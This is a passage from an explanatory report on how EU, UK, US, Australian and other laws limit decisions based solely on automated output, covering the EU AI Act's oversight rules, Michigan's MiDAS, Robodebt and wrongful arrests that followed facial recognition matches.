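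These duties concern what the overseer is able to do and don't set a minimum share of errors that she must catch. The experiments on human reviewers show that ability and performance can differ widely. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains that regulators can use a checklist, which is simple but may be ineffective, or test real overseers, which takes a lot of resources because they work in so many different settings. A regulator with a small budget will probably choose the checklist, and a police force could pass it with reviewers who approve every match.

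### Two people, except for the police

Article 14(5) adds a stronger rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. "Action" is broader than "adverse legal effect", so the rule would cover a security guard asking someone to leave a shop.

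The check may be less demanding than it sounds. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log both confirmations automatically. Neither text requires the second person to decide without knowing the first person's answer, so a colleague who sees that answer and clicks "confirm" might satisfy the rule while adding almost no evidence that the match is correct.

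EU or national lawmakers can also exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate. A casino in the EU that thought it had recognised a banned guest, as the one in Reno did, would need two people to confirm the match before acting on it. The police officer it called might be allowed to confirm the match alone, even though he can detain the guest. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 59* acknowledges that police use of AI can involve a significant imbalance of power and lead to surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty.

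Speed is the best argument for the exemption. An officer who has to find a colleague before acting on a live alert may lose a kidnapper in the crowd. This argument is usually weak for recordings, because the man in the still cashed his cheque days ago and a second examiner could check the match tomorrow. The Act makes no such distinction, but a national parliament could, by exempting only urgent live searches.

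### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if they do so based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Here "solely" refers to the basis for the prediction, so adding a human reviewer doesn't make the system lawful. Police may not use software that marks Marsh as a likely fraudster based only on his age, debts and neighbourhood, even if an officer reviews the result carefully.

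The ban doesn't cover software that helps a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. If Marsh's fingerprint is on the cheque, police may use software to help assess his role.

Risk assessments that don't rest solely on profiling are legal but classed as high-risk. A developer might therefore try to escape the ban by adding another kind of information to a profile, even if that information barely affects the prediction. Regulators could reasonably object that the system still depends on the profile in substance, but the law doesn't specify how much the other information must contribute.

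### Explanations and judges

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of almost any high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person believes these effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

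This right applies even when the decision isn't solely automated, unlike the right to an explanation that the CJEU enforced against Dun & Bradstreet. A benefits claimant could use it if a caseworker had made the final decision. Marsh might find it harder to use, because EU or national law can restrict the right, and police often have grounds for secrecy during an investigation.

AI systems that help judges to research facts and law, or to apply the law to a case, are also high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that finds similar cases and drafts passages for the final decision. *Recital 61*, in the Act's preamble, adds that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". No article of the Act repeats this, so it isn't binding. The ban in Article 26(10) refers to decisions by law enforcement authorities,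 so it doesn't clearly cover a court that convicts Marsh on the match alone.

### Which duties bind now

The EU has adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, but the GDPR part is still under negotiation. The AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main duties for high-risk systems had been due to apply on 2 August 2026, but those for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

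| Provision | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Police and prosecutors, through national law | No solely automated decision with an adverse or significant effect, unless a law allows it with safeguards | Already applies |
| Passenger data directive, as the court interprets it | Passenger information units and police | Individual human review of every hit | Already applies |
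| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | Providers and deployers | No crime prediction from profiling or personality alone | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(h) and 5(3) | Police using live identification | A permitted purpose, authorisation, and no adverse decision based solely on the output | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Providers of high-risk systems | Systems that people can understand, override and stop | 2 December 2027 |
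| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Providers and deployers of remote biometric identification | Confirmation by two people, with possible exemptions for police, migration, border and asylum authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(10) | Police searching recordings | Authorisation for targeted searches, and no adverse decision based solely on the output | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of listed high-risk systems | An explanation on request | 2 August 2026 on paper |

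Article 86 applies earlier because the Omnibus postponed only three sections of the Act, none of which contains it. But one of those sections contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a deployer can argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that nobody can claim an explanation before then. A person seeking an explanation can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in the annex, which already exists.

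If a system is already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply, the rules cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that buys face recognition software in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore search recordings for almost three years without being subject to Article 26(10). The EU's large shared databases for borders, asylum and policing have until the end of 2030 to comply if they, or the AI components in them, were in service before August 2027.

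This grace period doesn't affect the bans in Article 5. If police in an EU country matched Marsh's face today, the AI Act's rule against relying solely on the output would protect him only if they had used a live system. If they had searched with a still image, he would have to rely on that country's version of Article 11.

### What does "solely" mean?

Neither the Law Enforcement Directive nor the AI Act defines "solely". The detective in the earlier example spends an hour comparing the still with Marsh's licence photograph and has no other evidence. If "solely" refers to how the decision is made, she can have him arrested because a human really made it, but if it refers to the grounds for the decision, she cannot, because the output is still all she has.

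The wording of the AI Act favours the stricter interpretation. The directive restricts decisions based solely on automated *processing*, which excludes human study of a match, whereas the AI Act restricts decisions based solely on the system's *output*. That output can remain the only basis for an arrest however long someone studies it. The Act also deals with human verification separately, in Article 14(5). If verification were enough to satisfy the ban on sole reliance, the ban would add little wherever that article's two-person check applies.

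But the legislators took the phrase "adverse legal effect" from the directive, under which regulators ask whether a human was meaningfully involved. In its 2022 passenger data ruling, the court explained a very similar ban in terms of human review and did not demand independent evidence. Its 2017 opinion had forbidden measures based "solely and decisively" on automated results. "Decisively" suggests that the weight given to the output also matters, but the court didn't explain the word.

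The stricter interpretation fits the text of the AI Act better, but a judge who started from the older case law could easily reach the other conclusion. Until the court decides, a careful police force would look for corroboration before it arrests anyone.

### After a breach

The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million for breaking the bans in Article 5 and up to €15 million for breaking a deployer's duties under Article 26, or more for companies with a large turnover. It sets no maximum fine for refusing an explanation under Article 86, so penalties for that depend on national law. Each member state also decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a police force that arrests people on matches alone might not be fined.

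The Act also has no rule on what happens to the decision. Suppose police already suspect Marsh, search station recordings for him without authorisation and arrest him an hour later. They then request authorisation, and a judge refuses it the next day. The police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it, but no provision requires them to release Marsh or to disregard what he told them in custody.

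In June 2026, the CJEU held in a German employment case under the GDPR that national courts may use illegally collected data as evidence within limits, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that national courts may …*. The stakes are different in criminal cases, where whether a conviction stands after a breach depends largely on national procedure and the right to a fair trial.

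## How do countries outside the EU limit automated decisions?

Outside the EU, few laws forbid a decision merely because a machine made it. Britain repealed most of its ban in February 2026. The United States has never had a general ban, so people who lose a benefit or a public job because of a software decision usually rely on their constitutional right to a fair procedure. Australian law expressly let computers decide welfare cases, yet the government had to refund hundreds of millions of dollars because the computer's calculations didn't prove that people owed anything.

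### Britain: allowed, with safeguards

Britain kept its own copy of Article 22 of the GDPR after it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

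An organisation can now rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, and no longer has to fit within one of Article 22's three exceptions. But it must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result.

Britain keeps the old approach for sensitive data, so its law on face matches remains fairly close to the EU's. Suppose Daniel Marsh's bank is in Leeds. If its software freezes his account because of unusual payments, the freeze can be lawful as long as the four safeguards are in place. If it freezes the account because of a face match, the bank also needs either his explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law.

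A decision is solely automated under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The ICO says profiling is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge. Ministers can also declare, with Parliament's approval, that a particular kind of human role does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. A future government could therefore narrow the protection considerably without passing another Act.

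The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 gives two workplace examples. In the first, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement. In the second, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift without anyone reviewing it, so the decision is solely automated.

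The UK's safeguards apply after a solely automated decision. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an organisation must explain the particular outcome instead of repeating its privacy notice. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The organisation should also track how often its reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may reveal a fault in the system. It has up to a month to act on a challenge, and two more months if the case is complex, during which the person affected could miss several rent payments.

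Employers already seem to misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO gathered evidence from over 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (2026) and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions about applicants. Inside Privacy reports that many of them had described their tools as only supporting human recruiters. Under the old law, this mistake could make a rejection unlawful in itself. Now the main consequence is that rejected applicants don't receive safeguards they are entitled to, and may never find out.

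The guidance is still a draft. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026. In mid-November, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code, which it will consider when enforcing the law. It was collecting evidence on AI agents for the code until 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

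Unlike police under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, British police may automate a decision with an adverse legal effect without a law that specifically authorises this, unless the decision uses sensitive data. A face template is sensitive data, so in Marsh's case they would still need such a law or his explicit consent. Police can also withhold the safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

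The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision does not count as automated if an officer had that opportunity but signed the form without reading it.

### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law. Unemployment benefits count as property, and so does a public employee's job if the employer can dismiss her only for good cause. A state that takes either away must normally tell the person its reasons and give her a chance to answer them.

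In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out a test for how much procedure the government owes a person. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, the likely value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. An error rate is relevant evidence in an American due process case, whereas under Article 22 a court asks only whether a human really decided. But due process binds only governments, so Marsh couldn't use it against a private bank.

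#### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide who had committed fraud. The system compared employers' records with what claimants had reported. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS spread a person's quarterly income evenly across every week, including weeks when the person had truthfully reported earning nothing. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits for the remaining seven would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks.

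The system then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire with a ten-day deadline. Certain answers, or no reply, led automatically to a finding of fraud. Many people never saw the questions because the agency posted them only to online accounts, which people had stopped checking once their benefits ended.

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused Grant Bauserman, who had collected unemployment benefits for about six months, of fraud and demanded $19,910 (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022). He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June. It read the information he had sent only after that, concluded that he had been entitled to every payment, and returned the money.

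The agency later reviewed all the fraud findings from this period that people hadn't appealed. The results appear in the Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The investigators probably caught some errors, although the cases that reached them may also have been different from the start. Even so, nearly half of the findings that people had handled were not upheld on later review.

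The reversal rate measures false accusations of fraud, not false debts. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. A mismatch between two records may show an overpayment but not what the claimant intended, and an unanswered questionnaire adds very little evidence of intent.

The 93% error rate often given in press reports and court papers comes from an earlier, smaller review. Justia's summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) attributes the rate to the state's Auditor General, who examined 22,000 findings, while SBAM, a Michigan business association, attributes it to the agency. The full review reversed 43,928 findings, or about 70%. Carr (2024), *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, gives a roughly consistent figure of 40,000 wrongly accused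 people, since some people had more than one case.

Carr describes seized wages, foreclosed homes and bankruptcies in addition to the lost benefits. Carr also reports that when people challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce supporting evidence.

In *Cahoo*, a federal appeals court refused in 2019 to give several officials immunity from a lawsuit, because the right to a hearing before the state takes property was already clearly established. In Bauserman's case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in 2022 that people could claim damages from the state for violating its constitution. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third objected that nobody had asked the court to replace its earlier test, under which she would have refused damages. The court had to assume that Bauserman's allegations were true. The case never went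 to trial, because the state agreed that October to pay $20 million. A judge approved the settlement, which covered about 3,000 people, in January 2024.

Bauserman complained that the agency hadn't told him what it suspected or listened to his answer. An investigator who studied the computer's finding for an hour and confirmed it without contacting him would have violated the same right.

#### Houston's secret scores

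A hearing is of little use if nobody there can check the evidence. The Houston school district dismissed teachers based partly on scores from EVAAS, a program that estimates how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. The software company SAS kept the program's formulas secret, and the district didn't verify the scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores from what the company disclosed.

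The district also didn't promptly correct errors in individual scores, because recalculating one teacher's score could change the scores of others.

In May 2017, a federal judge let the teachers take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected their separate argument that using such scores was irrational. He reasoned that a government may rely on an imperfect measure, but that a person whose job depends on it must be able to challenge the result. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

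People were involved throughout. Principals observed lessons, managers recommended dismissals, and a teacher could ask for a hearing. But none of these people would have been able to check the score, so they couldn't have caught a miscalculation.

#### A risk score in sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score from a secret formula in sentencing, though only for limited purposes. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. Before sentencing, the trial court received a report from COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending by comparing him with a large group of other offenders. It rated Loomis as high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

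Loomis argued that he couldn't test the score because the company that made COMPAS wouldn't reveal how it weighted the factors. He also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, not one based on how similar people had behaved. The court replied that he could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had considered much else besides the score.

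Under the ruling, a Wisconsin judge may not use COMPAS to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score may help a judge decide whether an offender could live safely under supervision, but it may not be the deciding factor, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports to judges must also include warnings that the formula is secret, that no study had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

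The requirement for independent support resembles a corroboration rule, which Article 22 lacks, but it is hard to enforce. Almost every criminal file contains something that could justify a longer sentence, and a judge who has just read "high risk" may give that material more weight than she otherwise would, much as the labels swayed volunteers in Howard's face-matching experiment. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and he may well have been right, but neither he nor an appeal court could be sure.

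#### State laws for companies and insurers

Some US states have passed laws that also protect people from automated decisions by private companies. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or reduce care in California as medically unnecessary. Health insurers may still use software to approve claims. The stricter rule for refusals is sensible because a mistaken refusal can harm a patient's health, whereas a mistaken approval costs the insurer money.

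The California law doesn't set a minimum time for the doctor's review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which would leave little time for medical judgement before signing. Cigna disputed this account of its process.

California's privacy regulator has written broader rules that businesses must follow from January 2027. They cover automated decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. A business must notify people beforehand and explain the decision on request. It must usually let them opt out, although it can sometimes offer an appeal to a human instead. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is very similar to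 the British one and gives companies the same incentive to claim that their reviewers meet it.

Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and to offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the general duty of care and focuses on notice, explanations, correction of wrong data and human review after an unfavourable decision.

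### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department made the same mistake as Michigan on a larger scale. It had long compared its own records with tax data to find people who had been overpaid benefits. In 2015 it began a scheme, which Australians called Robodebt, that used this data to claim many more debts. From 2016 the scheme was mostly automated.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. The system divided this total by the number of fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income. People could correct this figure with payslips, sometimes from jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't, the department could demand repayment based on the average.

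Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Two people each earn A$26,000 in a year and receive the full benefit for 13 of its 26 fortnights. The first works for half the year, loses her job and then claims honestly. The second does all his paid work while he is claiming, and hides it. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight for both, so the system calculates the same debt:

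0.5 × (1,000 − 100) × 13 = A$5,850

| | Worked, then claimed | Worked while claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Debt according to the average | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$6,500 |

The calculation gives the same result for the honest claimant and the dishonest one, so it can't distinguish between them. An average is reliable only when someone's income is steady, and people who move in and out of benefits often have irregular earnings.

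The government raised about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts against some 433,000 people, and collected about A$750 million of that. For years, no court ruled on whether this was legal. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the department didn't appeal, so their decisions weren't binding in other cases. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in 2019, the department reduced her debt to zero, and her case ended without a ruling.

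The department took the tax refund of Deanna Amato, a local government employee, after claiming that she owed A$2,754. When she sued, the department obtained her pay records and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. In November 2019, the government conceded the case, and the Federal Court declared the demand invalid because the averaged income could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the debt.

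The concession didn't depend on the use of a computer. Australian social security law allowed the department to let computer programs make decisions, and staff had calculated many of the debts themselves in the scheme's first year. Those debts failed, like the automated ones, because no law let the department substitute an average for a person's real fortnightly income, and because the average didn't prove what that income had been. A clerk who checked the arithmetic and approved the debt couldn't have fixed either problem. If Parliament had chosen to base benefits on average income, the same calculation would have been good evidence.

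A rule like Article 22 would therefore have addressed only part of the problem. It could have stopped the fully automated demands, but the department might have complied by having staff confirm them. An officer with enough authority and information would have rejected many of the debts only if she had understood that a correct calculation didn't prove the person owed the money.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would require a change in the law, but the proposal ministers approved didn't say so. The commission blamed officials and ministers who ignored or concealed the problem. It wanted agencies to explain automated systems in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent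 experts examine the rules and algorithms, but it didn't recommend a ban on automated decisions.

The government had already agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### Brazil, China and Canada

Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally required a person to review an automated decision on request. The government removed this requirement before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change, so a company may use another program to review the decision.

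China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people refuse certain automated decisions. Canada has no single national rule that covers both companies and government. A federal directive grades government systems by their likely impact, from level I to level IV. Quebec has its own law for businesses and public bodies.

| Jurisdiction | What the person gets | Trigger | Must a human review? |
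|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | A review, and information about the criteria | A solely automated decision that affects the person's interests | No |
| China | An explanation, and a right to refuse | A solely automated decision with a major effect on the person's rights or interests | Not expressly |
| Canada, federal agencies | An explanation, and a way to challenge the decision | An automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision | Yes, before the final decision at levels III and IV |
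| Canada, Quebec | Notice, then reasons on request and a chance to comment | A decision based exclusively on automated processing | An employee able to review the decision must be available to receive comments |

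## Is a facial recognition match enough for an arrest?

American police need probable cause to arrest someone, and in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky held that a face match without corroboration does not provide it. The ruling may protect fewer people than it seems to, because detectives often show the suspect's photograph to a witness before making an arrest. The witness may pick him because he looks like the culprit, which is also why the software matched him.

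### What the judge sees

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable arrests and allows a warrant only on probable cause, supported by a sworn statement. The Supreme Court has described probable cause as a "fair probability", judged from all the circumstances, and has refused to put a percentage on it. This standard is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so police can lawfully arrest someone who turns out to be innocent.

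A good match might seem to be enough under that definition. In the earlier example of 1,000 police searches, 99.7% of matches were correct when the false positive rate was 0.1%, and few eyewitnesses are that reliable. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a dog's alert to drugs, which nobody can cross-examine, can provide probable cause if the dog has performed well in controlled tests. A police force could argue that well-tested software deserves the same treatment.

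But the argument depends on how the search worked. In the example, only 27% of matches were correct when the software always returned its top candidate. A judge who reads that software "matched" Daniel Marsh can't tell which kind of search produced his name, and the detective may not know either.

The judge also knows only what the detective chooses to tell her. Suppose the detective writes that "investigative resources" were used to identify the man in the footage as Daniel Marsh. This is true, and a busy judge might well sign the warrant. The judge might refuse if the detective wrote that software had compared a blurred still with 12 million photographs, that it always returns a candidate, and that no one had checked where Marsh was that day.

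People can later challenge a warrant if the officer left facts out of the application. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a warrant is invalid if an officer knowingly or recklessly made false statements that were needed for probable cause. Lower courts apply the same rule to omissions by adding the missing facts to the application and asking whether it would still have justified the warrant.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

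The Kentucky case began on 30 August 2024, when a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence. The teller refused, and Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026), published by an anonymous newsletter, gives the fullest account of what followed. The software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. At least one of these results had to be wrong, and Osorio's lawsuit doesn't explain why Kilmer chose him.

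In his application for an arrest warrant, Kilmer wrote that he had used "investigatory tools" to identify the suspect and didn't mention face recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, according to the newsletter, although ID Tech dates the arrest to 2024. Osorio spent more than two weeks in jail, and a grand jury indicted him for forgery. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2025, after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska.

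Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to dismiss the case. Meredith refused, holding that police may not arrest someone based on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. He reportedly compared an unverified match to an answer from a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy.

Meredith also relied on what Kilmer had left out. According to ID Tech, Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. An officer with a warrant can normally point out that a judge approved the arrest, but that approval carries little weight if the judge didn't know that the identification came from software.

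Kilmer's other defence was that Osorio hadn't overcome his *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. This defence is often strong when a technology is new, because there may be no earlier case with similar facts. But Meredith's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. Police have long needed evidence that they can explain to a judge, whether their suspicion comes from software or an anonymous telephone call.

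The ruling has several limits. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's plausible allegations are true, and Kilmer may still produce evidence that he had other grounds. An officer can usually appeal a refusal of qualified immunity before trial, and other judges don't have to follow a district court's decision. Meredith also didn't have to decide how much corroboration is enough. Kilmer's investigation, as alleged, included almost no corroboration, so a detective who had added a line-up could argue that her case was different.

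### Detroit: a witness who had seen only the video

Robert Williams's case shows how little a line-up can add to a facial recognition match. In October 2018, a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. A state police analyst ran a still from the security footage through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The analyst's report warned that the match was only an investigative lead and did not provide probable cause.

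Detectives then showed six photographs to a woman who worked for the shop's security contractor. She had only watched the footage and hadn't been in the shop during the theft. She picked Williams, and police used her choice to get a warrant. In January 2020 they arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

The report carried a clear warning, and the detectives did look for evidence beyond the match. But the woman had studied the same poor footage that the software had searched with, so she had no information about the thief that the software lacked, except perhaps how he moved.

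Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Police there may no longer arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They may not hold a line-up unless independent and reliable evidence connects the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to review every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

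### Fargo: the wrong photograph

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake military identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police blamed Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee who says she has never been to Fargo.

Fargo's police had no face recognition software, but police in neighbouring West Fargo did. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that West Fargo's officers searched with only the photograph on a fake card. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that the officers had also used pictures from the banks' cameras.

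This mistake would have undermined the case even if the software had been perfect. A correct match would have shown only that Lipps's face was on the card, not that she was the woman at the counter, since a fraudster can put anybody's picture on a fake card.

A Fargo officer then looked at Lipps's social media and decided that she resembled the suspect closely enough, according to her lawyer, quoted in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Lipps disputes the resemblance, and A&E reports that her lawsuit points to differences in build, facial features and tattoos. West Fargo police never sought charges in their own case because they didn't have enough evidence against anyone.

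Lipps was in custody for over five months. Police say officers in Tennessee first arrested her in July for a probation violation, and that it is unclear how much of her detention there was due to the fraud case. But she then spent about eight weeks in custody in North Dakota. According to police, the detective didn't know for the first five of those weeks that she had arrived. He interviewed her on 19 December, and she was free five days later.

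Records that already existed placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Her lawyer said the charges ended fairly quickly once the prosecution received those records, but he didn't know why that took months.

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, defended the arrest by noting that a prosecutor had requested the warrant and a judge had found probable cause, according to FindLaw. But the prosecutor and the judge both relied on the detectives' mistaken account. Zibolski also said his department "would not have allowed" the use of West Fargo's software, as quoted in Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026).

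In March 2026 Zibolski admitted errors, apologised for the damage to public trust, and banned his officers from using other local forces' face recognition. He did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Prosecutors had dismissed the charges but can still charge her again. She is suing the city and the detective for $10 million.

### Jacksonville: evidence left out

The ACLU's complaint for Robert Dillon, the Fort Myers man discussed earlier, describes a longer series of failures. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a Jacksonville Beach restaurant with him. Local police asked the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office to run a facial recognition search for the man, and the results included Dillon, who lived over 300 miles away.

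The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, showed a line-up to a witness who hadn't seen the incident with the girl, and the witness picked Dillon. O'Connell applied for a warrant in July 2024, almost nine months after the incident. Besides the omissions described earlier, he allegedly left out Dillon's emphatic denial and the physical differences between Dillon and the suspect. Nine months was enough time to check Dillon's account, so urgency can't explain the omissions.

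Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged his truck to pay for his release before prosecutors dropped the charges. The police force in his case had a written order against acting solely on a search result. According to the complaint, the order didn't specify what corroboration officers needed or what they had to tell a judge.

The Sheriff's Office has made similar mistakes in its own investigations. After a false match and a line-up, it had Jalil Richardson brought from Charlotte, North Carolina, over a car theft, and he spent nearly three months in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) reports on another innocent man, called "Nick", whom a court separated from his daughter. A judge ordered officials to erase the record of his case, but a police report survived.

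| Person | Picture used in the search | What police treated as confirmation | What pointed to innocence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osorio | Still from a bank camera | Nothing, according to his lawsuit | He was at work in Nebraska |
| Williams | Still from a shop camera | A line-up shown to someone who had only watched the video | He didn't match the thief when officers compared them in person |
| Lipps | Photograph on a fake identity card | An officer's look at her social media | Records placed her in Tennessee |
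| Dillon | Still from a restaurant camera | A line-up shown to a witness who hadn't seen the crime | He lived over 300 miles away, and his vehicles weren't recorded nearby |

In three of these cases, the best evidence of innocence was the person's location, not their appearance. A detective who has only a face match should therefore ask about the suspect's whereabouts before seeking a warrant.

### How many cases are there?

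The ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States as of July 2026. Its list doesn't include Osorio, "Nick" or Jason Killinger, the man arrested at the Reno casino, so the true number is higher.

The known cases of mistaken arrest show how police can misuse a match, but not what share of arrests based on matches are mistaken. Many cases never become known, because an innocent person may plead guilty to get out of jail or may never learn that software produced his name. Police also run a very large number of searches, and nobody has published how many lead to correct arrests.

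### Why a line-up can repeat the error

In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs. The witnesses could have made this mistake even if they were careful, because the software had selected people who looked like the culprit.

The usual way of building a line-up makes this worse. Police surround the suspect's photograph with *fillers*, pictures of people known to be innocent, chosen to resemble the suspect so that he doesn't stand out. But if Marsh is an innocent lookalike, the fillers were chosen to match him and not the culprit, so he will generally look more like the culprit than they do and be the best available choice.

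Suppose that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. They pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police found him through, say, a tip, but 45% of the time if software chose him for his looks. These figures are invented, but they show how much the source of the suspect matters:

| | Innocent suspect from a tip | Innocent suspect from a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a pick | 60 / 10 = 6 | 60 / 45 = 1.3 |
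| Chance of guilt before the line-up | 27% | 27% |
| Chance of guilt after a pick | 69% | 33% |

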